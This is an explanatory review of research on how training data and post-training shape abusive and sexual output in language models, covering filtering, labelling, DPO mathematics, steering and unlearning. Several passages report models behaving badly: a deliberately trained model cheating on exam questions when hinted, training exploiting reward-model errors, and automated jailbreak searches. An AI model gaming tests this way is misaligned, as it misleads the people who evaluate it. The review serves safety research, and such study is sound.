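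The judgements behind these figures were not very reliable. Baheti and colleagues measured agreement between workers with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Alpha was 0.42 for whether a comment was offensive and only 0.22 for whether it agreed with another comment. For the models' replies, the second value fell to 0.18, partly because some replies made little sense. The workers judged about a quarter of DialoGPT's replies and an eighth of GPT-3's implausible.

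To reduce the noise, Baheti and colleagues counted a reply as agreeing if at least two of the five workers thought so. The combined labels closely matched those of a careful in-house annotator on 40 conversations. They also ran automatic classifiers on five million Reddit conversations and found that users agreed with offensive comments about three times as often as with safe ones. This evidence is weaker than the sample size suggests, because they had trained the classifiers on ToxiChat's own labels and the classifiers often misjudged agreement. The difference between 42% and 13% is large enough that its direction is probably right, but its exact size is uncertain.

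Offensive context also made the models more offensive. Across all 2,000 conversations, the workers judged 9% of DialoGPT's replies and 19% of GPT-3's to be offensive, both lower than the rate for people's replies. In a later test on 500 conversations that ended with an offensive comment, a classifier flagged about 30% of DialoGPT's replies and 41% of GPT-3's. The two tests used different judges, so only the direction of the change is safe to interpret.

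People's offensive comments targeted both individuals and groups, such as women, religious people and LGBTQ people. The models' offensive replies tended to be personal attacks, though they also often targeted women. This makes the replies closer to harassment than a toxicity score alone would indicate, at least when they attack a celebrity or another user in the conversation.

Removing conversations with offensive phrases from DialoGPT's training data apparently led the model to write offensive replies without swearing. Only 3% of its offensive replies contained a swearword or similar term, compared with 40% of GPT-3's and 66% of those written by people.

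A third chatbot, Facebook's Blender, shows that a chatbot can reply politely and still agree with an offensive comment. Its developers first trained it on 1.5 billion Reddit conversations and then on about 5,000 polite ones. Two annotators compared it with DialoGPT on 250 conversations that ended with an offensive comment. They judged 14% of Blender's replies offensive, compared with 26% of DialoGPT's, but Blender agreed with the offensive comment more often (26% compared with 21%). Many of its replies were friendly and sympathetic, which can amount to taking the abuser's side in an abusive conversation.

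### Larger and newer models

If larger models learn the frequencies in their data more accurately, they should distinguish hostile openings from harmless ones more sharply. DeepMind's Gopher experiments are a fairly clean test of this, because the company trained models ranging from 44 million to 280 billion weights on the same data and for the same number of tokens. The researchers used a tenth of the openings that Gehman and colleagues collected and generated 25 continuations for each.

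As openings became more toxic, the models' continuations did too, and the increase was steeper for larger models. The effect of size levelled off at around 7 billion weights. On average, every model's continuations were less toxic than the openings.

When the models were given no opening text, toxicity was low and did not rise with model size. It was slightly below the level in the training data, so the models did not amplify hostile text overall. The sampling method may explain part of the difference, since it excluded the least likely tokens. Both results fit the frequency argument well. Larger models do not generate more hostile text in general, but they are better at predicting when a hostile continuation is likely.

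A separate test supports the idea that larger models recognise hostility better. Each model was given examples of toxic and harmless comments and then classified new ones. The smallest models did no better than guessing. Given a toxic comment and a harmless one, the largest model ranked them correctly about 76% of the time, well below the rate for specialised classifiers.

Gehman and colleagues had found almost no effect of size when they compared two versions of GPT-2, one about three times as large as the other. Both produced at least one toxic continuation for 47% of non-toxic openings, and the larger version was slightly less toxic after toxic ones. This is consistent with the Gopher result, because the Gopher models differ in size by a factor of more than 6,000, and the smaller GPT-2 already produced a toxic continuation for 87% of toxic openings, which left little room for an increase.

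The effect of size also depends on the rest of the context. When DeepMind's researchers put a description of a respectful assistant before the conversation, toxicity tended to fall slightly as models grew, except after the most toxic questions. They suggest that polite instructions influence larger models more, just as a hostile opening does. They also cite a 2021 study by Askell and colleagues that found a similar effect with a different model and toxicity classifier. In another experiment, however, questions written by Gopher itself led the version prompted to be polite to insult its user.

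*Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu, 2026) tested five base models from 2022 to 2024 on toxic and non-toxic openings from an existing safety test. For Gemma 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the reported "toxicity probability" was 98% to 99.5% after toxic openings and 21% to 22% or slightly lower after non-toxic ones. The post-trained versions of Llama and Mistral had lower figures after both kinds of opening.

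The meaning of these percentages is unclear. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu define them as average toxicity scores, but Mistral's average would then be 0.995, which is higher than the maximum score they report for it, 0.86. The figures are more likely to be the share of openings with at least one toxic continuation, as in the 2020 experiments. Even then, they aren't directly comparable with GPT-2's results, because the openings differ and Perspective has changed since 2020. The large difference between toxic and non-toxic openings is still informative, because it appears within each model.

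This study also has some direct evidence on sexual text, because Perspective scores it separately. After toxic openings, the base models' outputs scored higher on sexual content, insults and profanity than on threats or attacks on identity. In the few outputs that the researchers read closely, the continuation was usually the same kind of text as the opening, such as sexual text after a sexual opening, but its severity varied without a clear pattern. These examples can illustrate the frequency argument, but they are too few to establish it for sexual text.

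Public measurements of newer base models are scarce, partly because developers of commercial chatbots rarely release the versions without post-training. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (2026) replicates the 2020 experiments, again using GPT-2, in part because the model needs little computing power.

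## What changes when hostile text is removed from or added to the data

A good way to test whether data causes hostile output is to train models of the same design on different text. Comparing existing models such as GPT-1 and GPT-3 is a weaker test because they differ in size as well as training text. Researchers who varied only the text found that base models produced more toxic text when their training data contained more of it. It is less clear that developers should remove all hostile text, because a model trained on some of it can be easier to correct later.

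### Further training for GPT-2

Gehman and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 on about 150,000 documents from OpenWebText, none of which supplied the test openings. They trained one copy of the model on only non-toxic documents and another on only toxic ones. In a separate test, they banned certain words from the output without changing the training. The table shows how often at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

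| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Non-toxic openings | Toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 47% | 87% |
| Further training on clean text | 9% | 22% | 58% |
| Further training on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |
| Banned-word list | 28% | 42% | 81% |

This is strong evidence that the training text itself matters, because the two retrained copies started from the same weights. The number of extra documents was only about 2% of the number in GPT-2's original training data. Even the copy retrained on toxic text produced such text less often after a non-toxic opening than with no opening, presumably because a harmless half-sentence makes a harmless ending more likely.

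The banned-word list did much less. It was the same list that C4's developers used, and the program set the probability of every word on it to zero. The figure for non-toxic openings fell by only five points, even though Perspective relies heavily on swearwords. With the ban in place, a model can still produce the many insults that contain no listed word.

Filtering the training data with the list, as C4's developers did, does not solve the problem either. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a model on C4, and it still produced toxic text after 44% of non-toxic openings.

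### Filtering before training starts

Welbl and colleagues at DeepMind then trained three more models, each with 1.4 billion weights, from scratch on filtered versions of C4. They scored the documents with Perspective and removed those above a threshold.

| Highest toxicity score allowed | Documents kept | Toxic output after non-toxic openings | Toxic output after toxic openings |
|---|---|---|---|
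| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Perspective gave only 0.6% of C4's documents a toxicity score of 0.5 or higher, so even the mildest filter removed mostly pages rated as probably harmless. The experiment cannot show how much of the improvement came from removing that 0.6%. The strictest filter removed more than three quarters of the collection, and a model trained on the rest still produced toxic text after 41% of toxic openings.

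Some of the remaining toxicity was measurement error. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each sample from each model. The raters agreed that filtering had made the output less toxic, which is reassuring because Perspective was used both to filter and to score. But they considered most of the heavily filtered models' outputs that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. For the model with the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Pushing the score down further might therefore remove harmless mentions of gay people without making the model less abusive.

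### What filtering costs

The strictest filter also made the model worse at predicting text. Its loss on ordinary C4 pages was about the same as that of an unfiltered model less than a third its size. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, its accuracy fell from 50% to 35%. The loss rose by 34% on the most toxic documents and by 7% on the least toxic ones. The filter is partly meant to raise the loss on toxic text, but the increase on harmless text is an unwanted side effect.

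Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, measured the drawbacks of filtering more broadly by training 28 models with 1.5 billion weights each. They started with a version of C4 without the word-list filter and removed documents whose Perspective scores exceeded various thresholds. Heavier filtering reduced toxic output but made the models worse at identifying toxic text, even after further training on that task. Removing every document that scored above 0.3 left 61% of the data and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7% on average.

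Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that the models may have done worse at question answering simply because they had less data, but their own results show that this explanation is incomplete. A quality filter that left only 46% of C4 raised average performance by 0.7%. Removing the least toxic 8% of documents raised it by 1.7% and produced the best results on every test of toxicity detection.

One likely reason is that toxic documents are often well written. In both collections that Longpre and colleagues examined, documents with high toxicity scores were much longer than average and rated higher for quality. Books were an extreme case, with well-edited sentences but also strong language and erotic scenes. This also helps explain why quality filtering made the models' output more toxic. A developer who filters only for quality may therefore get a model that is more capable but also more abusive.

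Filtering worsens a model's predictions of text by or about some groups more than others. Before filtering, the DeepMind model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Every filter made its predictions worse, especially for sentences about women. Predictions also worsened more for text about Hispanic Americans than for text about European Americans, and more for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. The model was already much worse at predicting African American English, so filtering widened an existing gap.

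*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar problem with several ways of making a model less toxic. The researchers gave models text in different dialects and text that mentioned different groups, then assessed the quality of the output with human ratings and automatic measures. The methods made the models less useful for African American English and for text that mentioned minorities. Xu and colleagues trace this to misleading patterns in toxicity datasets. For example, if comments that mention gay people are often abusive in a dataset, a method that relies on it can treat the mention itself as a sign of abuse.

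### Adding 4chan posts

Longpre and colleagues had shown that models trained on more toxic text are better at recognising it. Li and colleagues asked whether training on such text could also make toxicity easier to suppress after pretraining. They trained Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion weights, on C4 mixed with 4chan posts. They trained two models for each mixture, raising the 4chan share from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points. They kept the amount of C4 text at about 20 billion tokens, so a shortage of ordinary text could not explain any damage to the models.

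Without further treatment, the models trained with 4chan data were more toxic, as expected from the GPT-2 experiment. On 3,000 of the sentence openings that Gehman and colleagues collected, toxicity rose from 31 to 46 on a scale of 0 to 100 when 4chan made up 10% of the data. The models also became steadily better at detecting toxic text. Their general knowledge hardly changed. When trained on the same total amount of text, they all scored 31% to 33% on MMLU, a four-choice exam where guessing would score 25%.

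Li and colleagues explain the possible benefit in terms of how a model represents concepts. The model turns text into lists of numbers called activations, and a concept such as toxicity can correspond to a direction in the space of those numbers. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over all other concepts j

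where each v is a direction of length 1. A value of 0 means that the direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means that it coincides with another one or points exactly the opposite way.

Li and colleagues trained a tiny model that had to represent twelve patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were highly entangled, meaning that their directions overlapped with those of other patterns. When the researchers added more examples of these rare patterns, the entanglement fell sharply towards the average for the others. A model trained on very little hostile text might likewise represent toxicity in a direction that it also uses for unrelated things.

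The evidence from Olmo-1B is less direct. The model has 384 attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in the text. For each head, Li and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that uses the head's activations to distinguish toxic from harmless text. In the model with 25% 4chan data, the probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average, and more of them reached high accuracy. This shows that the model separated toxic from harmless text more cleanly, but Li and colleagues measured the toxicity direction's overlap with other concepts only in the tiny model.

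### Steering the activations

Li and colleagues then tried several ways to make the models less toxic, including activation steering, which changes the activations as the model generates text but leaves the weights unchanged. Researchers first find a direction in the activations that separates toxic from harmless text. At each new token, they then shift the activations of selected attention heads towards the harmless side. Li and colleagues steered 30 heads at three strengths.

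Entanglement matters here because pushing activations in one direction also moves them along any direction that overlaps with it. If toxicity had an overlap of 0.8 with a harmless concept, pushing the activations 10 units away from toxicity would also move them 8 units away from the harmless concept. With an overlap of 0.3, they would move only 3 units away from it.

They compared steering to two alternatives, a polite instruction in the context and post-training. The post-training was either supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers, or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains it on pairs of better and worse answers. The table shows toxicity on the same openings, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets. Lower is better for both.

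| Treatment | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31 (2.60) | 46 (2.62) |
| Polite instruction | 31 (2.62) | 25 (2.62) |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 28 (2.68) | 26 (2.71) |
| DPO | 30 (2.71) | 13 (2.73) |
| Weak steering | 25 (2.63) | 20 (2.65) |
| Medium steering | 20 (2.72) | 14 (2.85) |
| Strong steering | 13 (2.88) | 7 (3.23) |

The model trained with 4chan data started out much more toxic than the clean one, but was less toxic after every treatment. The DPO result is the most convincing, because the model's toxicity was less than half the clean model's and its loss was almost the same. With supervised fine-tuning, the final difference in toxicity was only about two points.

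The result for strong steering is less impressive than it looks because the 4chan model's loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23. That means the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by almost half on average. It is fairer to compare settings with similar losses. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14 at a loss of 2.85, while strong steering of the clean model gave 13 at 2.88. On these openings, the 4chan model's advantage therefore disappears under heavy steering, though some remains under weak steering.

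The 4chan model kept a clearer advantage on ToxiGen, the set of statements about demographic groups, scoring 8 at those two settings while the clean model scored 20. But Li and colleagues also used ToxiGen to train their probes, and the steering directions probably came from those probes. If so, this test favours steering, and the sentence openings are the more independent check.

They also tested resistance to an automated attack that searches for text that will make a model comply with harmful requests. Under strong steering, the attack succeeded on 46% of 200 requests with the clean model and 38.5% with the 4chan model. This difference of 15 requests could be due to chance. Without steering, the attack succeeded about 80% of the time on both models.

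With steering, toxicity was lowest when 4chan text made up about 10% of the training data, and it rose again beyond that. With DPO, 10% and 15% were almost equally good and 20% was worse. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the right amount by experiment. The best share could be quite different for a larger model. In a collection of seven trillion tokens, 10% would be 700 billion tokens, more than a hundred times the amount of 4chan text in the study's largest mixture.

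The experiment covers only one small model, and no human checked the toxicity scores from Perspective. It is good evidence that removing all toxic text can make later correction harder, but it does not show that adding forum abuse would improve a commercial chatbot.

### Labelling hostile text

Another option is to keep hostile text and label it. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) tried this with models of 124 million weights, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and called the method conditional training. They used Detoxify to score the toxicity of every sentence in about two million documents, then put a "good" marker before each sentence with a low score and a "bad" marker before the others. To generate text, they gave the model the good marker first.

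The earlier example, in which hostile text follows a phrase 60% of the time, shows why this might work. If the labels were perfect, every hostile sentence would have the bad marker, so hostile text would never follow the phrase in sentences with the good marker. The model would still learn what abuse looks like, but only in sentences with the bad marker, which the developer can avoid using.

Without any opening text, the output's average toxicity score was 0.0141 with ordinary training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering out toxic documents also worked well, but unlike conditional training, it reduced accuracy on LAMBADA. Adding the markers only for the last half or the last tenth of training was less effective than using them throughout.

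Korbak and colleagues also had another language model write provocative prompts over ten rounds, building on the ones that had worked best. The model with conditional training remained much less toxic than the ordinary one, but its average toxicity rose over the rounds and showed no clear sign of levelling off. Labels can therefore make hostile output rarer, but a persistent user may still find it.

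Other tests of labelling were less successful. When Gehman and colleagues added toxicity labels during GPT-2's further training, toxic output after non-toxic openings fell only from 47% to 43%. They added the labels late and to whole documents. Korbak and colleagues found that labelling individual sentences worked substantially better. Li and colleagues tried two published labelling methods on Olmo-1B. Toxicity on ToxiGen fell by about half, but on the sentence openings it fell only from 31 to 28 with one method and to 30 with the other. The large improvement Korbak and colleagues report also depends on Detoxify, which they used both to label the text and to score the results.

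### Rewriting harmful pages

Developers can also rewrite harmful pages so that models learn something different from them. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) graded web pages for harm from 0 to 5 and used a language model to rewrite those graded 1 to 3. One page showed a souvenir postcard of a lynching. The model rewrote it as a conversation in which a parent explains the history of racist violence to a child.

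They turned the worst pages, those graded 4 or 5, into conversations in which an assistant declines a harmful request and explains why. Some of the requests were for harassment or sexual content. They then turned these conversations into essays on the same moral lessons.

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this material, then gave them all similar post-training that included examples of refusals. After this, all the models refused nearly every harmful request. Even harmless extra training can weaken refusals, so the researchers tested whether these would last by training the models further on school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards.

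| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only pages with grade 0 | 43.8% |
| Grade 0 pages and rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above and refusals | 25.1% |
| The above and moral essays | 20.0% |

A further version, which used warning tags, reached about 8%. During pretraining, Maini and colleagues inserted a tag at random points in harmful pages. When the model later generated text, a program compared several possible continuations and repeatedly discarded the half most likely to be followed by the tag. Adding the tags only in post-training left the figure at about 30%.

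The model trained only on the safest pages did worse than the one trained on raw text. Maini and colleagues suggest that it could not learn how to respond to unsafe patterns because it had never seen them. This agrees with the results of Li and colleagues, but the difference is only five percentage points and has no reported margin of error. The test also measures compliance with many kinds of harmful request, not the toxicity of the output. A filtered model could produce fewer insults when it continues ordinary sentences and still be worse at refusing a direct request for abuse.

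A follow-up with the same model size supports the finding on safe pages. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started with safe pages only and added the rewritten and refusal data at different points. With ordinary sampling, the base model that never received this data was the least safe, and models that received it after 20% or 60% of pretraining were the safest. Adding the data earlier made safe and harmful text easier to distinguish in the activations, especially with warning tags. Several of the researchers also worked on the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

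Two other papers also cast doubt on filtering, though for different kinds of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) examines the effect of removing text about misbehaving AI systems. When models also received many examples of well-behaved AI, the removal helped slightly before post-training, but the benefit largely disappeared afterwards. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) concludes that with enough computing power, no existing filter is likely to produce a better model than unfiltered Common Crawl. That conclusion concerns general performance, so a developer could still filter to reduce abuse, but would have to justify filtering by that reduction alone.

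*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that the objection may not apply to every kind of filtering. Models trained without text from a specialist field such as medicine could still recognise that field reliably, as they must to refuse questions about it. The suggested explanation is that the field's vocabulary is unfamiliar to them. Unfamiliar vocabulary would be a less useful sign of abuse, because most of the words in an insult also appear in harmless text. Filtering may therefore work better for removing specialist knowledge than for teaching a model to recognise harassment.

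### No separate test of sexual text

None of the studies described here separates the effect of sexual text from that of hostile text. Longpre and colleagues, for instance, count profane, explicit, insulting and threatening text together as toxic. They come closest to testing sexual text separately, by training a model on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 sources, with the books removed. Books had the most sexual content of any source they examined. Removing the books, which made up about 7% of the data, reduced a combined measure of toxic output by 6.2%.

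That result is weak evidence about sexual text. The books were also unusually profane and toxic, and the researchers measured how toxic the output was, not how explicit. Much of the 6.2% comes from one test of bias in which the score fell from 4.6 to 4.0, a difference smaller than the stated uncertainty of either score. After non-toxic openings, toxicity fell only from 45.4 to 43.5.

Pretraining treats sexual text like any other text, so by the frequency argument, removing erotica should make explicit continuations rarer. Researchers could test this by training one model on a collection that includes erotica and another on the same collection with the erotica replaced by an equal amount of other fiction, then scoring how explicit each model's output is.

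## What later training suppresses and what it leaves in place

Post-training makes explicit and abusive replies much rarer but leaves most of what a model learned from the web in place. This is partly because a widely used training objective adjusts the starting model's probabilities without reducing any of them to zero, so the model can still produce hostile text when the context strongly favours it. Studies of small open models also found that the components that produce toxic words remain after training that suppresses toxic output.

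### Training on example answers

Supervised fine-tuning works like pretraining on a small set of chosen examples. Suppose a user asks for a sexual story about a named colleague and the developer supplies a refusal as the answer. Training raises the probability of each token in the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. The probabilities at each position sum to 1, so other openings, including the first words of the story, become less likely overall.

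The requested story never appears in the safety training examples, so the model gets no direct signal about how to continue it. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding that standard safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. If a reply begins as a story anyway, the patterns from pretraining have more influence on what follows.

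### Training on a reward

Reward-based training uses bad answers as well as good ones. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual version in three stages. Developers first fine-tune the model on good examples. They then have it write pairs of answers, ask people which answer in each pair is better, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model is often a copy of the language model that outputs a single score, r, instead of next-token probabilities. A common assumption is that people prefer answer A to answer B with probability

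exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Equal scores then mean an even split, and a lead of 2 points means that 88% of choices favour A.

In the third stage, the language model writes answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm changes the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. If an abusive answer gets a low score, training directly reduces the probability of that text.

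Maximising the score alone would ruin the model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that the ideal result would be a model that writes only the highest-scoring text. When OpenAI researchers rewarded positive writing with no safeguard against this, their model produced exclamation marks and strings of repeated words, as Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) report in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

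objective = average reward − β · KL(trained model ‖ starting model)

The number β determines how much extra reward justifies a given departure.

### What the penalty preserves

This objective has an exact ideal solution. For a request x and an answer y, it is

p_new(y | x) = p_old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives a short proof. The objective can be rewritten as a constant minus β times the KL divergence between the trained model and the model in the formula. That divergence is smallest when the two models match, so the best possible trained model is the one in the formula. Korbak, Perez and Buckley interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

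The formula multiplies each of the old probabilities by a positive number, so any reply that the starting model could give keeps some probability. Suppose that each reply is either hostile or harmless and that harmless replies score higher by a fixed gap. Training then divides the odds of a hostile reply by exp(gap/β), which is about 148 for a gap of 5β.

| Chance of a hostile reply before training | After training, gap of 5β | After training, gap of 10β |
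|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04% | 0.0002% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 0.007% |
| 95% | 11% | 0.09% |

With a gap of 5β, training reduces a 5% chance of a hostile reply to about 0.04%, or one reply in 2,800. If the context has raised the starting chance to 60%, as the phrase in the earlier example did, training reduces it to about 1%, which is still about 28 times the chance in the first context. Before training, the hostile reply was only 12 times as likely in the second context as in the first. Training has made hostile text rare in both contexts but has increased the relative effect of context.

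A probability of zero would require an infinitely low reward. Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which excludes every text that contains a curse word and keeps all other texts in their original proportions. A program can imitate this target by discarding any output that contains a curse word and generating another. This method works when a list of words defines what to exclude, but no such list can identify harassment.

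### Training directly on pairs

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has the same ideal solution but needs no separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues rearrange the formula to express the reward through the language model's own probabilities:

r(x, y) = β log [p_new(y | x) / p_old(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

For two answers to the same request, the last term is identical and cancels out. This leaves a loss that a program can compute from pairs of answers. With y⁺ as the better answer and y⁻ as the worse one, it is

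loss = −log σ(β log [p_new(y⁺ | x) / p_old(y⁺ | x)] − β log [p_new(y⁻ | x) / p_old(y⁻ | x)])

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability.

Before training, the new and old probabilities are the same, so the loss is 0.69 for every pair. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of a polite answer and halves that of an abusive one, the loss falls to 0.22. If β is 0.5, the same change reduces the loss only to 0.41, so a smaller β pushes the model further from its starting point. Each update raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one and gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly.

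### Where real training departs from the ideal

Real training only approximates this solution. In one test, Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier in place of human raters, which let them estimate the highest reward possible for a given departure from the starting model. After training on two million continuations, their model's reward was still well below that maximum, though more training closed most of the gap. The penalty can also matter less than the mathematics implies. According to *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the model has moved a certain distance from the starting model.

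The reward gap also probably varies by context. Reward models learn from human choices, which can be inconsistent. When OpenAI's raters chose the most positive of four continuations, two raters agreed only 38% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. Korbak and colleagues note that training can also exploit a reward model's errors. If a reward model fails to detect a polite insult, the gap for that insult may be close to zero, and training will then do little to make it rarer.

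The formula also treats each request separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. Training on some abusive requests can therefore reduce abuse in response to requests outside the training data, but it is hard to predict how far this extends. The starting model has usually had supervised fine-tuning too, so its chance of writing hostile text may already be low. The figures of 0.04% and 1% illustrate why context keeps its influence, but they can't be used to predict how often a particular chatbot will write abuse.

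### OpenAI's reversed reward

A coding error at OpenAI in 2019 showed how strongly a reward can affect explicit output. Ziegler and colleagues were training a 774-million-weight version of GPT-2 to continue book passages in a positive, happy way. They told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive text as strongly negative, even if it expressed a positive attitude.

A change to the code then reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that raters liked least. Such an error would usually produce gibberish, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The two reversals apparently cancelled out for that term, so training still favoured natural language. The model soon wrote only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed the problem only after training had finished.

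Under this formula, a rare kind of text could become common. With the sign reversed, a reward gap of 5β multiplies the odds of explicit text by 148 instead of dividing them by 148, which would raise a starting chance of 0.1% to about 13%. A gap of 10β would raise it to about 96%.

The accident helps separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the training data. Nobody added erotica to the training text for the faulty run. The model had already learned from web pages and then from a collection of books, a type of source that Longpre and colleagues later found to be unusually high in sexual content. The reward changed how often the model used what it had learned. The raters' instructions made the error worse because they led the reward model to give explicit text very low scores, which the bug turned into high rewards.

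Training data still limits what later training can bring out, since no reward in the formula can raise a probability of zero. In practice, reinforcement learning also has few examples to reinforce if a model almost never produces the rewarded text. However, the evidence from OpenAI is a short account of one faulty run. Ziegler and colleagues did not report how many outputs they examined or repeat the run with a model trained on cleaner text, so we cannot tell how much sexual training data such a failure requires.

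A reward can also go wrong without a coding error. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) examines how reward models can come to prefer the wrong answers after fine-tuning on just 1,000 pairs of medical or financial responses.

### What DPO left inside GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, compared the internals of GPT-2 Medium before and after DPO. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 neurons. A neuron becomes active when the model's activations match a certain pattern. It then adds a fixed list of numbers, called its value vector, to those activations, which makes some words more likely and others less.

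The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments to find a direction that separates toxic from harmless text. They then selected the 128 value vectors closest to this direction. Some of these vectors promoted insults, and at least one mainly promoted sexual words, so the study offers some evidence about both harassing and sexually explicit text.

Lee and colleagues created 24,576 pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences for DPO. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary one, and the rejected continuation was one they had steered towards toxicity. DPO lowered the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 on 1,199 of the openings that Gehman and colleagues collected, chosen because they lead to extremely toxic text.

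DPO had barely changed the weights, and the toxic value vectors pointed in almost exactly the same directions as before. Small changes across many earlier neurons had shifted the activations so that they triggered the toxic neurons less often. DPO had therefore bypassed the toxic components without removing them. To check this, Lee and colleagues made a few of those neurons easier to activate, and toxicity returned to 0.458. This is good evidence that the components still worked, although a chatbot's user cannot make the same change by typing, because it requires access to the weights.

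Lee and colleagues hypothesise that the changes were small and widespread because DPO penalises departures from the starting model. This is consistent with the DPO formula, but the penalty applies to the model's output and does not determine which weights change.

A follow-up study, which Lee co-wrote, corrected part of the explanation. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) examined GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B. They set the 256 most toxic neurons in each original model to their post-DPO activity levels, which reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity. Most of the effect came from small shifts across all the neurons. About half of the neurons moved the activations away from the toxic direction and the rest moved them towards it, with a net reduction in toxicity.

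The original explanation was therefore too simple, but the finding that DPO left the toxic components in place held up, since the value vectors were nearly unchanged in all four models. Both studies used base models and a narrow round of training against toxicity. Commercial developers do far more post-training, which may change more of the model.

### Steering with sparse autoencoders

If the toxic components remain, another option is to suppress them while the model writes. Li and colleagues did this with steering directions in their 4chan experiment. In *Breaking Bad Tokens*, Goyal, Rathi and colleagues (2025) tried a more selective method based on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that represents a model's activations using a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature corresponds to a concept people can recognise.

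The researchers ran profane and derogatory words through existing autoencoders, recorded which features responded, and discarded the irrelevant ones by hand. To steer the model, they subtracted a toxic feature's direction from the model's activations while it generated text. They tested five steering strengths on the 1,199 prompts that Lee and colleagues had used.

In GPT-2 Small, the strongest steering reduced toxicity almost to zero, but nearly all of the output was incoherent at strengths of 1.5 and above. Gemma 2 2B's fluency stayed fairly stable under most settings. Its toxicity score fell to 0.11 at the highest strength, compared with the 0.49 that Yang and colleagues measured for the unsteered model with the same openings and classifier. Steering had little effect on either model's scores in seven general language tests.

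Goyal and colleagues then asked the post-trained version of Gemma about the history of swearwords and the harm that slurs cause. At moderate steering strengths, the steered model gave much the same explanations as the unsteered one, with some offensive words censored or altered. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the researchers judged a small set of answers by reading them and gave no scores. Steering does not change the weights, so it could not have erased the knowledge they contain. The test shows only that the model could still use that knowledge while steering suppressed its toxic output.

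### Attempts to remove the ability

Unlearning methods go further by changing a model's weights to remove an ability. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (Atil, Gupta and Passonneau, 2026) tested this on four models with 7 to 8 billion weights. Methods designed to remove dangerous knowledge reduced toxicity by only 2% to 3%, while a method designed for toxicity reduced it by 6% to 24%. The toxicity method trained the model so that its activations for toxic text no longer pointed in the toxic direction at any of nine layers.

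The researchers targeted several layers because the toxic direction varied considerably from one layer to another. This variation helps explain why toxicity is hard to remove from a model. Even with the better method, most of the toxic output remained.

Switching off components can also damage a model's ordinary language. In *Where Does Toxicity Live?* (2026), one such intervention on Llama 3.2 3B raised perplexity (higher is worse) from 13 to 135 on one of two datasets, while weakening the components instead raised it only to 22. The damage was much smaller on the other dataset.

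He et al. studied whether suppression lasts when developers continue training a model. They used models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave. When the prompt contained a hint at a wrong answer, one version of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, cheated on 70% of exam questions that it could otherwise answer. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this rate to 6%. A new method reduced it to 2% by making the model continue from partly written bad answers and rewarding it for recovering.

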